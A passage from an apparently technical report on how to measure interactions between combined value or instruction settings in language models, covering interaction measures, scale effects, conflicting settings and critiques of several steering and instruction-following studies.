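Here Ȳ_A(*a*) is the average score with A at level *a*, taken over the levels of B, and Ȳ_B(*b*) is the equivalent for B. The next table shows both measures calculated from two different baselines, using the candour scores averaged over tradition.

| Candour, kindness | Score | ξ from low, low | ξ from high, low | π from low, low | π from high, low |
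|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −16 |
| High, low | 83 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Low, high | 33 | 0 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| High, high | 57 | −32 | 0 | 0 | −16 |

With the low, low cell as the baseline, the conventional interaction effect is 32 points lower for the high, high cell than for the low, low cell. With the other baseline, it is the same for both cells. The AMIE is 16 points higher for the high, low cell than for the high, high cell with either baseline.

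We can see why by regrouping the formula. Let R(*a*, *b*) = Y(*a*, *b*) − Ȳ_A(*a*) − Ȳ_B(*b*). Then π(*a*, *b*) = R(*a*, *b*) − R(*a*₀, *b*₀). R(*a*, *b*) doesn't depend on the baseline, so a new baseline only changes the constant subtracted from every AMIE, and the differences between the AMIEs stay the same. The conventional effect can't be split up like this, because its middle terms mix the combination's levels with the baseline's. It is also zero for any combination that shares a level with the baseline.

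The AMIE is easy to misread, though. In the table, high candour with high kindness has an AMIE of 0 relative to the low, low baseline because both cells are 8 points below what the main effects predict. This doesn't mean that the two settings combine well, and the difference of differences is −32. A developer who wants to know what happens when kindness is added to a candid model should use the difference of differences. Egami and Imai say that the choice of measure should depend on the question, and that averaged measures like theirs may be of little use for finding the best combination. The same is surely true for finding the worst one, which the universal claim requires.

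The AMIE also depends on how common each level is. If only 20% of clients want high kindness, the average effect of candour rises from 40 to 49.6, as above, and the AMIE of the high, high cell changes from 0 to −9.6, even though the scores are the same. An analyst who reports AMIEs therefore needs to state the weights used.

The AMIE is useful partly because it breaks the effect of a whole combination into parts. Moving all three values from low to high raises the candour score by 20 points, from 32 to 52. With equal weights, candour contributes 40, kindness −10, tradition −4, the three two-way terms 0 each and the three-way term −6.

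### Graded levels

When a factor has more than two levels, a single number can't describe its interaction with another factor. Two factors with three levels each have four independent interaction terms, and two with four levels each, like the graded attitudes that Kim and colleagues requested, have nine. A test of whether all the terms are zero gives the same result for conventional effects as for AMIEs, but it doesn't show which combinations of levels produce the interaction.

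The analyst calculates an interaction from contrasts, which are sets of weights that add up to zero. Multiplying a contrast for one factor by a contrast for another gives the weights for their interaction. *Causal Inference in Rebuilding and Extending the Recondite Bridge between Finite Population* (2016) describes this method for factors with any number of levels. The sign table is the same method with weights of −1 and +1.

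Suppose the candour setting can be low, medium or high. The scores are 30, 55 and 80 with kindness low, and 30, 55 and 60 with kindness high. Weights of −1, 0 and 1 measure the overall rise, which is 50 with kindness low and 30 with kindness high, so the interaction is −20. Weights of 1, −2 and 1 measure the bend, which is 0 with kindness low and −20 with kindness high. The bends differ because high kindness reduces the gain only on the step from medium to high candour. A two-level experiment on low and medium candour would have found no interaction.

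### The compound prompt study

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a full factorial experiment on instructions that programmers often combine. Three factors had three levels each:

- Format: no requirement, JSON or XML (two standard formats for structured data)
- Persona: none, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience
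- Urgency: none, a request to be thorough and accurate, or an emergency with jobs at risk

The experiment covered all 27 cells. In each cell, five OpenAI models answered the same 164 programming problems, for a total of 22,140 answers. The score is the percentage of problems for which the code passed every test.

For each of the eight cells with all three kinds of constraint, they calculated

I = Y_actual − (Y_base + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

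where Y_base is the score with no constraints and each Δ is the change when one constraint appears alone. They call this the three-way interaction, but it isn't one. In the candour example, the separate effects from the all-low cell are 50, 0 and −10, so the prediction for all three settings high is 32 + 50 + 0 − 10 = 72. The actual score is 52 and the residual is −20. This is the sum of all four interactions from the 0/1 regression, −20 + 12 + 12 − 24. The three-way term alone is −24. If the final score had been 76 instead of 52, the three-way interaction would have been zero and the residual +4.

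The residual is still useful because it measures the error a developer would make by predicting the combination's result from tests of each setting alone. But it doesn't show whether that error requires all three settings or just two of them.

| Model | No constraints | Range over 27 cells | Average residual | Residuals below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% to 84.8% | −7.6 | 8 of 8 |
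| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% to 87.8% | −4.2 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% to 90.2% | +1.7 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% to 90.9% | +1.3 | 2 of 8 |

The largest residual was −12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency. Adding the separate effects gave a prediction of 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2%. Jadhav and colleagues left the fifth model, o3-mini, out of this analysis. It scored 59.8% with no constraints and between 77% and 92% with any constraints, so adding the separate gains would predict a score above 100%.

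The paper calls the pattern in the GPT-4o models "super-additive degradation". The word "degradation" is misleading, because six of the eight triple combinations beat GPT-4o-mini's score with no constraints, and the other two were one problem short of it. Format and urgency each helped when used alone, but the combinations scored lower than the sum of the separate gains predicted.

The true three-way interaction can also be calculated from the reported averages. They imply that GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of problems with no constraints, 77.8% on average with one, 79.3% with two and 78.4% with three. The average three-way interaction is therefore 78.4 − (3 × 79.3) + (3 × 77.8) − 73.8, or about 0.1 points. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about +1 point. Individual three-way interactions may be larger and cancel out, but on average the residuals come from interactions between pairs of constraints.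 In GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of the residual comes from the interaction between format and urgency, which averages about −10 points and which a two-factor experiment would have detected. The average score was 80.2% with a format alone, 82.6% with urgency alone and about 79% with both, compared with an additive prediction of 89%.

The "8 of 8" result is weaker evidence than eight independent residuals would be, because all eight use the same no-constraint score. Each residual equals the triple-cell score, minus the three single-constraint scores, plus twice the no-constraint score. If GPT-4o-mini had solved six more of the 164 problems with no constraints, all eight residuals would have risen by 7.3 points and their average would have been close to zero.

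The significance tests also can't show whether the constraints interact. Jadhav and colleagues compared pairs of cells on the same problems, but testing for an interaction takes at least four cells. One test compared GPT-4o-mini's best single-constraint cell, at 82.9%, with its worst triple cell, at 73.2% (p = 0.004). Picking the best and worst cells after seeing the results exaggerates the difference.

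Jadhav and colleagues suggest using XML instead of JSON because JSON had the larger residuals in GPT-4o-mini, averaging −10.7 against −4.6 for XML. But in GPT-4o, XML had the larger residuals, averaging −7.3 against −1.1 for JSON. They attribute the better results of the GPT-4.1 models to training that emphasised following instructions. This is plausible, but those models started close to 90% and had little to gain from any single constraint, which left less room for the combined gains to differ from the sum of the individual ones. All of these models are now well behind the best available, but the study's general conclusion still holds. Tests of single constraints predicted an average of 86% for GPT-4o-mini's triple combinations, and the actual average was 78%.

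### Interactions that depend on the scale

Adding percentages is questionable because the resulting interaction can depend on the model's starting rate. Suppose two settings each multiply the odds of a candid answer by four, regardless of the other setting. If the model starts with 50% candid answers, either setting alone raises the rate to 80% and both together raise it to 94%. The additive prediction is 110%, so the interaction is −16 points. If the model starts at 10%, either setting alone raises the rate to 31% and both together raise it to 64%. The additive prediction is 52%, so the interaction is +12 points. In log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) where *p* is the probability of a candid answer, the two effects add up exactly in both cases, so there is no interaction.

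This happens because equal steps in log-odds become smaller steps in percentage points near 0% and 100%. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists yes-or-no outcomes and bounded rating scales among the situations where the choice of scale can make an interaction appear or disappear. Nearly all scores in steering experiments are of these two types.

The problem can also arise without a ceiling. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The two changes are equal in kilometres per hour but very different in minutes, and both units are valid.

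Psychologists have long known about this, although Wagenmakers and colleagues found that most had ignored it. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an experiment in which people forget faster under one condition than another, judging by the percentage of correct answers. That percentage is only an indirect measure of memory, which is what researchers want to know about. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the quality of a memory to the chance of a correct answer. The conclusion held under two of the curves, but the difference in forgetting disappeared under another and reversed under the last.

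A curved relationship can also come from an unobserved step between the settings and the outcome. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) imagine runners preparing for a race. Registering early adds two training runs a week and having a running partner adds one, so the effects on training add up. But each extra run helps less than the one before, so a partner takes five minutes off a late registrant's race time and one minute off an early registrant's.

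Activation steering has the same structure. When two fixed steering vectors are added to a model's activations at the same layer, their effects on those activations add up by construction. The model's later computation is nonlinear, so the candour scores may still show an interaction. A researcher can't tell from that interaction alone whether the two values interfere with each other inside the model.

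An operator may not care whether the size of an interaction depends on the scale. If adding kindness lowers candour from 82 to 62, the client has a problem even if the drop would look smaller on another scale. Whether a model delivers what people ask for should be judged on the scale they used to set their target. The choice of scale matters more for explaining a failure, comparing interactions between models with different starting points, or using an additive model to predict untested cells. It makes sense to choose the scale before seeing the data, and to report yes-or-no outcomes in both percentage points and log-odds.

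### Crossover interactions

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. In the candour example with tradition set high, raising kindness increases the candour score from 22 to 34 when the candour setting is low, but reduces it from 84 to 52 when the candour setting is high. Such a change of scale can't turn a rise into a fall, so kindness will still have opposite effects at the two candour settings, a pattern called a crossover interaction. When neither factor's effect changes direction, there is always some rescaling that removes the interaction.

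With tradition set low, kindness has no effect at low candour (both scores are 32) and lowers the score by 20 points at high candour. Loftus counted cases like this as crossovers, because no rescaling can separate two equal scores. Wagenmakers and colleagues classed them separately, as on the cusp between removable and nonremovable. An interaction is on the cusp only if one of the effects is exactly zero, which no experiment can establish. If the true scores at low candour were 32 and 31, the interaction would be removable. The two-by-two table at the start of this report is also on the cusp, because kindness left low candour at 2 and cut high candour from 8 to 4.

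In a two-by-two design with −1/+1 coding, there is a crossover whenever the interaction coefficient is larger in absolute value than at least one main effect coefficient. In the candour example the interaction is −8 and kindness is −5, so the averages over tradition cross over: kindness adds 6 points at low candour and removes 26 at high candour. Garcia-Marques and colleagues point out that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design can always be explained away as a result of the scale, even if it is a main effect. Kindness has the smallest effect here. It is negative on average, but a scale that exaggerated differences among low scores could make it positive.

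All of this applies to rescaling the average score in each cell. If the analyst instead rescales individual responses and then averages them, the order of two cell averages can change when scores vary much more in one cell than in the other.

By this standard, the interaction between format and urgency in GPT-4o-mini was a crossover. Requiring a format raised the average score by about 6 points without urgency and lowered it by about 4 with urgency, so a ceiling effect can't fully explain the interaction. But the reversal amounts to about six problems out of 164, which is weak evidence.

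### When success rates multiply

Suppose a client requests ten value settings and the model satisfies each of them 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, it will satisfy all ten in 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of responses. In general, *n* settings with success rate *p* give a joint success rate of *p*ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows even if the settings don't interfere. Measured steerability will therefore show this decline under any definition that requires every value to be right, like that of Kim and colleagues.

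The natural baseline for joint success is therefore the product of the individual success rates. For two settings that each succeed 90% of the time, adding the failure rates gives a similar prediction, 80% joint success compared with 81% from the product. For ten such settings, adding the failure rates predicts that the model will never succeed, while the product predicts 35%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so whether there is an interaction again depends on the choice of scale.

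A joint success rate can differ from the product of the separate rates for two reasons. The success rate for each setting may change when the others are present, which is an interaction, or the failures may cluster in the same responses, which raises the joint rate without changing the separate rates. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to score each setting both alone and within the combination.

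Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, did this for instructions that a program can check. For writing tasks they combined up to ten instructions about keywords, length, punctuation and so on. They kept the task the same while varying the number of instructions, and compared two products with the real joint success rate of six models. The average errors were:

| Success rates used in the product | 5 instructions | 10 instructions |
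|---|---|---|
| Each instruction given alone | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Each instruction within the combination | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The small errors in the bottom row suggest that failures were close to independent once the whole prompt was fixed. The large errors in the top row arose because individual instructions became harder to follow when combined with others. In a similar test on programming, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97% of the time when this was the only instruction. With five other instructions in the prompt, these rates fell to 20% and 2%, a drop that the product of isolated success rates would not have captured.

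Harada and colleagues also predicted joint success fairly well from the number of instructions alone. Their model's average error at ten instructions was 0.02 when they fitted it to data that included other ten-instruction prompts, but 0.15 when they fitted it only to prompts with five or fewer. Results from small combinations therefore predicted results from large ones poorly, even for simple instructions.

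Value settings are harder to score, which matters more for joint success than for averages. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the responses to five instructions, it estimated a joint success rate of 82%, while a program that checked the same responses found 57%. The overestimate grew with the number of instructions, so using a judge like this would hide much of the decline the experiment was meant to measure.

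They also chose only instructions that a single response could satisfy together, and excluded pairs such as all capitals and all lower case. The decline they found therefore came from failures at tasks that were possible. With values, an experimenter can't always be sure that any response can satisfy every setting.

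## Settings that conflict

Suppose a developer has set both candour and kindness high, and a user shows the model a poem. If the poem is good, honest praise satisfies both settings. If it is bad, the model can still satisfy both by explaining the poem's faults gently. But if the user asks only for a mark out of ten, a candid mark for a bad poem is low and a kind one is high, so no mark satisfies both settings. An experimenter therefore needs to check whether any response could have met a target before counting a miss as the model's failure.

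### Sorting the prompts

For any two values, it helps to sort prompts into three types:

- On a single-value prompt, at most one of the values matters. A question about the known faults of a dishwasher calls for candour but leaves little scope for kindness.
- On a compatible prompt, both values matter and one response can serve both, as when the user asks for comments on a good poem.
- On a conflict prompt, serving one value comes at the expense of the other, as when the user wants a mark for a bad poem.

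Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, define when two values conflict. A scenario has a description *d*, a set *A* of two possible actions, and two values *v*₁ and *v*₂. Each value is a function that picks one of the actions, and the values conflict if *v*₁(*d*, *A*) ≠ *v*₂(*d*, *A*). Such scenarios are hard to write. Liu and colleagues generated 20 for each of 2,029 pairs of values, and their quality checks removed nearly three quarters of the scenarios.

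This definition suits a choice between two actions, but a model that writes freely has countless possible responses, so the test is whether any of them serves both values. *SEIF* (2026), which concerns training models to follow instructions, similarly treats instructions as conflicting only if no possible output could satisfy them all. Under this rule, a demand for one sentence in three paragraphs is a conflict, but a tight word limit is only difficult to meet.

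Value settings are rarely precise enough for a rule to identify which ones conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt to find instructions that could conflict, and the prompt excludes any that are too vague to have a clear opposite. When He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *ConInstruct*, a set of prompts with contradictory instructions, their annotators rewrote ambiguous cases. For example, "150–200 words" doesn't clearly contradict "brief", because "brief", like the value setting "be kind", has no fixed limit.

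Researchers can test whether a prompt puts two values in conflict by asking people, or a strong model, to write the best response they can that serves both values. If any attempt scores about as high on each value as a response written for that value alone, the prompt is compatible. If no attempt does, the prompt is probably a conflict prompt, though someone might still find a better response.

### A trade-off is not an interaction

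As an earlier example showed, one setting can lower a score that another raises without the two interacting, and this can also happen on a conflict prompt. Suppose a model's candour score is 90 out of 100 when only candour is high, 10 when only kindness is high, and 50 when both or neither are high. With −1/+1 coding, the coefficients are +20 for candour, −20 for kindness and 0 for the interaction.

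Another model might give the candid answer whenever both settings are high, scoring 90 in that cell instead of 50. Raising kindness then lowers the score by 40 points when candour is low and has no effect when candour is high, so the interaction coefficient is +10. Candour dominates in this model, whereas the first balances the two values. The table also includes a model in which kindness dominates, and a compatible prompt for comparison.

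| Case | Neither high | Candour only | Kindness only | Both high | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible prompt | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict, balance | 50 | 90 | 10 | 50 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Conflict, candour dominates | 50 | 90 | 10 | 90 | +30 | −10 | +10 |
| Conflict, kindness dominates | 50 | 90 | 10 | 10 | +10 | −30 | −10 |

The model in which candour dominates scores 90 for candour when both settings are high. If the two scores on this prompt always sum to 100, it scores only 10 for kindness in that cell, and the interaction coefficient for kindness is −10. Comparing models on candour alone would favour this one and miss its low kindness score. Interactions of opposite sign on the two scores therefore suggest that one value dominates, while negative interactions on both suggest that the combination damages the response. For instance, if both scores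 fell to 30 when both settings were high, each interaction would be −5.

A model can average 50 by balancing the values in each answer, or by giving the candid answer half the time and the kind answer the other half. The order of the instructions might decide which answer it gives. He et al. found that when two instructions contradicted each other, models were more likely to follow the later one. A model that always did so would have an interaction of +10 on candour when the candour instruction came last and −10 when it came first. The interaction would average zero over both orders, so the model would look balanced. The spread of scores within the cell and the interaction for each order are worth checking before calling a model balanced.

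### Why prompt type should be a factor

When different types of prompt are pooled, the measured interaction depends on the proportion of each type. Suppose half the prompts are compatible and half are conflict prompts on which kindness dominates. If the interaction on candour is 0 for the compatible prompts and −10 for the conflict prompts, the pooled figure is −5. If only one prompt in ten is a conflict prompt, the pooled figure is −1, and a real failure is easy to miss. Making prompt type a factor gives a separate A×B interaction for each type, and the three-way interaction measures how much the A×B interaction differs between types.

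Some evidence suggests that models treat values differently when the values compete. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions that represented different moral concerns, such as care or loyalty. They asked models about one action at a time and also had them choose between two, three or all six. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that represented sanctity when it had alternatives, but agreed with it comparatively often when asked about it alone. Llama-3-70b often chose the action that represented authority over other actions, but rejected it when asked about it alone. The form of the question changed along with the amount of competition, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

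A similar problem affects any comparison between types of prompt. An experimenter can run the same prompt at every value setting, but can't turn a compatible prompt into a conflict prompt without rewriting it. If the conflict prompts are mostly about medicine and the compatible ones mostly about poetry, a difference between types may be due to topic. Matched prompts reduce this risk, for example by having the same user show the same bad poem and ask for either detailed comments or a single mark.

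Conflict prompts also differ in which value the user favours. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated requests from random pairs of values, then rewrote each neutral request in two versions, one favouring each value. One of their requests asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats, so the prompt already contains an instruction about candour. If most prompts in a set lean the same way, one value could appear to dominate, so experimenters should balance the slants or make slant a factor.

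### What counts as success

When no response can meet both settings, researchers need another definition of success. They can state which value comes first. For the bad poem, a low mark is then correct if candour comes first, and a high mark if kindness does. They can instead ask for a compromise, such as a score between 40 and 60 on both values. The model could also say that the requests conflict, and then either ask what the user wants or explain its choice.

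The same responses can pass one of these tests and fail another. The model in which candour dominates passes under "candour first" but fails the test for compromise, while the balanced model does the opposite. Anyone who chose the criterion after seeing the data could report both models as successes, calling the first decisive and the second fair-minded. The experimenter must therefore fix the criterion, including any tolerance, before seeing the data.

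Whether a reply mentions the conflict needs a separate score, because a reply that only asks a question may rate low on both values. He et al. sorted responses by whether the model ignored the conflict, asked for clarification, or pointed out the conflict and resolved it. With one or two conflicts in a prompt, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them 45% of the time, asking for clarification in 36% of cases and resolving them itself in 9%. Both models were much better at spotting conflicts when asked directly whether a prompt contained any.

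Adding an instruction to look for conflicts raised GPT-4o's rate of asking for clarification from 1% to 96% on prompts with one conflict, but the model also asked on 40% of prompts that had none. GPT-4o is no longer current, but the experiment shows why a test that rewards naming conflicts also needs prompts without conflicts. If every prompt contained a conflict, a model that always asked for clarification would get full marks.

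A loose criterion can pass very different responses, as Zhang and colleagues found when they checked responses from five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. All five models failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which the models disagreed strongly. Many of these failures pointed to contradictions or ambiguities in the Spec. The three models that acted as judges agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the Spec's principles differently.

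An experimenter also can't expect a model to follow its own usual priorities, because it may not have any. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and tested whether the answers fitted a consistent ranking. They used six sets of violations and presented the violations in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed either the ranking or where the answers departed from it. Averaging each model's results across all the tests gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, but for some of them it matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent.

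When settings conflict, a stated priority between them is usually the best criterion for judging responses in an experiment. It defines which value each response should favour, and reversing it shows whether the model follows the rule or would have favoured the prioritised value anyway.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Writing good conflict prompts for every pair of ten values would take a lot of work. Psychologists have a theory about which pairs of human values are likely to conflict. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed values on opposite sides. Schwartz (2022) describes two main oppositions:

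- Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition)
- Self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence)

The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Universalism means concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence means concern for people close to oneself.

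Schwartz writes that people pursue opposed values, "but not in a single act". They do so through different acts, at different times and in different settings. This suggests that opposed values will conflict most when a prompt calls for one decision, whereas a long conversation gives a model more chances to serve both.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the circle to choose pairs of conflicting values. Crossing power and achievement with universalism and benevolence gave four pairs. Crossing self-direction, stimulation and hedonism with the three conservation values gave eight more, because they left out hedonism against security on the grounds that hedonism's main tensions are with conformity and tradition. For each of the 12 pairs, they wrote three scenarios, one each from public, professional and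 personal life. In one scenario, a country plans a water project that would give it regional dominance but ruin ecosystems downstream.

A judge scored how strongly responses from ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, expressed a value. The models' priorities in conflict scenarios differed from those they reported on a standard questionnaire. Benevolence and tradition gained relative priority in all ten models, while conformity and power lost it in nine. Asking models about their values in the abstract is therefore a poor substitute for testing them with conflict prompts.

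The models were easy to steer in either direction. Each scenario had a neutral version and two that asked the model to argue for opposite sides. In 93 of 100 model-value pairs, the value scored highest when the model argued for it, lower in the neutral version, and lowest when the model argued against it. The average gap between arguing for and against a value was 2.46 points on a six-point scale.

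These versions correspond to three of the four cells in a factorial design: neither value high, only A high and only B high. No version had both high, so the study can't measure an interaction or show whether a model would balance the values. Kim and colleagues did steer opposed values together. The study also used only opposed pairs, so it relies on the theory's predictions without testing them against neighbouring values.

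### Whether steering follows the circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors reproduce the circle. They used a finer version of the circle with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a similarity of cos(18°) ≈ 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. For each steering method, they built a vector for every value, subtracted the average of all 20, and compared the similarities between the vectors with the predictions.

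The result depended on the method used to find the vectors. Some methods compare a model's activations on answers that express a value with its activations on neutral answers. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model without instruction tuning, these methods gave rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with the theory. Methods that adjust a vector to make the wanted answers more likely gave only 0.03 to 0.12, although they steered the target values about as well. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, which is closer to what most people use, the best correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33.

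The reported p-value for the 0.51 result, below 10⁻¹³, is too low because its calculation assumes that the 190 pairs of values are independent, when they come from only 20 vectors. Even if the correlation is accurate, it leaves about three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. The circle is a reasonable way to choose candidate pairs, but an experimenter should still test them.

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. The methods that matched the circle better tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposed ones, which they count as a strength because human values are related in the same way. But for a client who wants both self-direction and tradition, lowering one whenever the other rises is unwanted spillover. If two steering vectors were exact opposites, adding both at equal strength would leave the model unsteered.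 On a conflict prompt this would look like balance, but on a compatible prompt the model would miss a response that served both values. Here again, the experimenter needs both types of prompt to tell cancellation from balance.

Researchers can also look for related values by comparing a model's activations. Liu and colleagues trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' activations was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45.

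They also tested how well different groupings of values matched these training effects, measured in standard deviations above random groupings. Categories based on activations scored 2.61, those based partly on Schwartz's theory scored 1.62, and those based on the similarity of descriptions scored 0.95. The theory therefore adds information that comparing descriptions doesn't provide, but measurements from models match the effects better.

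### Constitutional Value Potentials

*Constitutional Value Potentials* examines whether a model's behavior in some value conflicts can predict its behavior in others. It covers ten values: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy, fairness, wellbeing, non-manipulation, transparency and compliance with the operator's rules. Its 379 requests cover 16 pairs of these values. In one, the user asks for a glowing five-star review of a cousin's café that the user hasn't visited, which sets honesty against helpfulness.

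In the main tests, the model receives each request under two system prompts with opposite priority clauses. For example, one tells the model to prevent harm first, even if the answer becomes less complete, and the other tells it to give the fully useful answer, even at some risk. A judge model then scores how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two scores shows which value the response favored.

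For each pair of values, the method first finds a direction in the activations that predicts which value will win. It then finds the single axis, *a*, that best captures what these directions have in common. Each value gets a position λ on that axis, and the predicted direction for values *i* and *j* is (λᵢ − λⱼ)*a*. If harmlessness lies 0.7 above helpfulness and honesty lies 0.5 above helpfulness, then harmlessness must lie 0.2 above honesty. The method can therefore predict whether harmlessness or honesty will win without labelled examples of that conflict.

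The study left out one pair of settings at a time and used activations from the whole response to predict which responses for that pair violated the priority clause. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen response that complied. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five open models, the average AUROC for the left-out pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The study excluded pairs for which the clause alone nearly determined the outcome, because those would have been too easy to predict.

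With labelled examples from the same pair, the method could also predict violations before the model wrote anything. On three pairs, its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the prompt text.

The steering tests used Qwen2.5-7B and requests with no priority clause. Pushing the activations first one way and then the other changed the difference between the judge's two scores by these average amounts over eight pairs:

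| Direction used for steering | Average swing |
|---|---|
| Composed from other pairs | 42.8 points |
| Fitted to the pair itself | 59.0 points |
| Random | 3.2 points |

The composed directions moved all eight pairs the intended way, though the effect was small for the pair of honesty and wellbeing. This is good evidence that different conflicts share something inside the model, but it comes from one model and one layer, with 40 responses per pair for each direction and strength, and no error bars. Some of the requests had also been used to choose the steering settings.

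The conflicts may have something quite general in common. In a related test on ten pairs, steering with a direction fitted to a different pair still produced a swing of more than 10 points in 86% of comparisons. A single axis common to all the pairs worked about as well on average as each pair's own direction (52.1 points against 50.4). This axis seems mainly to separate doing what the user wants from protecting something else. A developer could use it to make a model more cautious overall, but probably couldn't use it to get high privacy and low fairness in the same response.

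Conflicts between what the study calls protective values, such as honesty, privacy and fairness, aligned less well with the common axis. For fairness against privacy, the alignment was close to zero in two of the models. Predictions from the first ten pairs correctly put non-manipulation above wellbeing in two Qwen models, but wrongly put honesty and fairness above privacy. Privacy and fairness had each appeared in only one of those ten pairs, so there was little data for placing them.

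Some of the prompts may not create a true conflict between the two values. The judge's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 81.2% of the Qwen2.5 responses on the first ten pairs, but in only 45.6% of those on the six protective pairs added later. In the remaining responses, the model may have compromised, failed both values or served both, in which case the prompt was not a true conflict prompt. Reporting both scores would separate these cases, since 90–90, 50–50 and 10–10 responses all have a difference of zero. Running the same requests with each value set separately to low or high would also measure the interaction between the values, which reversing a priority clause can't do.

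## What experiments with combined settings have found

Many experimenters have given language models several settings at once, but few have run all the cells needed to measure an interaction. Their results still show which combinations cause problems. Most experiments on values put the settings in a prompt, while most that combine steering vectors use simpler traits such as language or length.

### Two and five values in one prompt

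Kim and colleagues steered pairs of values by asking models to answer as a person who holds both at stated strengths. The pairs came from four lists, one each of values, moral concerns, duties and rights, with four or five pairs from each list (the paper's main text and appendix differ on the number). Some pairs were similar, such as benevolence and universalism, and others were opposed, such as conformity and hedonism. They used four combinations of settings for each pair: (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −2).

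Pairs of similar values combined well. Scores moved further on whichever value had the higher setting, a pattern Kim and colleagues describe as approximately additive. When the values were opposed, models tended to favour one of them. For example, when the prompt rejected both conformity and hedonism, one score fell markedly while the other fell less or rose slightly.

"Additive" here means only that the direction of the change followed the ratio of the two settings, whereas in a factorial experiment it would mean that the scores matched an additive prediction. The four combinations also don't form a two-by-two table. They lack (1, 1) for a table with levels 1 and 2, and (2, −2) and (−2, 2) for one with levels −2 and 2.

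The missing combinations with opposite signs matter because spillover probably makes some combinations easier to achieve and others harder. If two similar values raise each other, increasing both is easy, but increasing one while decreasing the other is hard. The reverse holds for opposed values. The four combinations tested therefore covered the easiest cases for similar pairs and the hardest cases for opposed pairs.

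Spillover alone could also explain why one value seems to dominate. Suppose that rejecting conformity lowers the conformity score by 6 and raises hedonism by 4, while rejecting hedonism lowers hedonism by 3 and leaves conformity unchanged. If the effects add up, rejecting both lowers conformity by 6 and raises hedonism by 1, which matches the reported pattern without any interaction. Models also resisted moving away from hedonism when that was the only request, and refusals were most common at −2, so part of the failure may not come from combining values.

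In a related test reported in the appendix, the prompt named two narrow values instead of a broad one. Asking models to reject conformity left the conformity score at 4.7 on a scale from −10 to 10. Asking them to reject both following rules and conforming to other people's expectations lowered it to −1.7. In the other seven comparisons, the broad and narrow requests gave scores within 1.5 points of each other. The test didn't include each narrow value alone, so it can't show whether their effects add, but it suggests that some settings fail because the wording is too general.

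The five-value test used five arrangements of (2, 1, 1, −1, −2). The value set to 2 dominated the result, and negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. With universalism at 2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended up near neutral. Conformity sometimes fell when universalism was at 2, even when the model was prompted for slightly more conformity.

These results don't establish an interaction, because the most strongly requested value would usually score highest in an additive model too. To show that it suppresses the others, an experimenter would have to vary its setting while holding theirs fixed, which is impossible because the five settings always add up to the same total. The test also has too few arrangements to estimate the interactions. Even with linear effects, a model with five main effects, ten pairwise interactions and a constant would have 16 unknowns for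 each score, and the test provides only five averages.

The prompts may also favour the strongest value. In one published example, the persona strongly values pleasure, slightly values achievement and power, slightly rejects independence and strongly rejects excitement. The question is whether to give savings to charity or spend them on a luxury. All six models whose answers appear in the paper chose the luxury. That choice fits the persona's love of pleasure, but the question gives a model little reason to express the persona's dislike of excitement.

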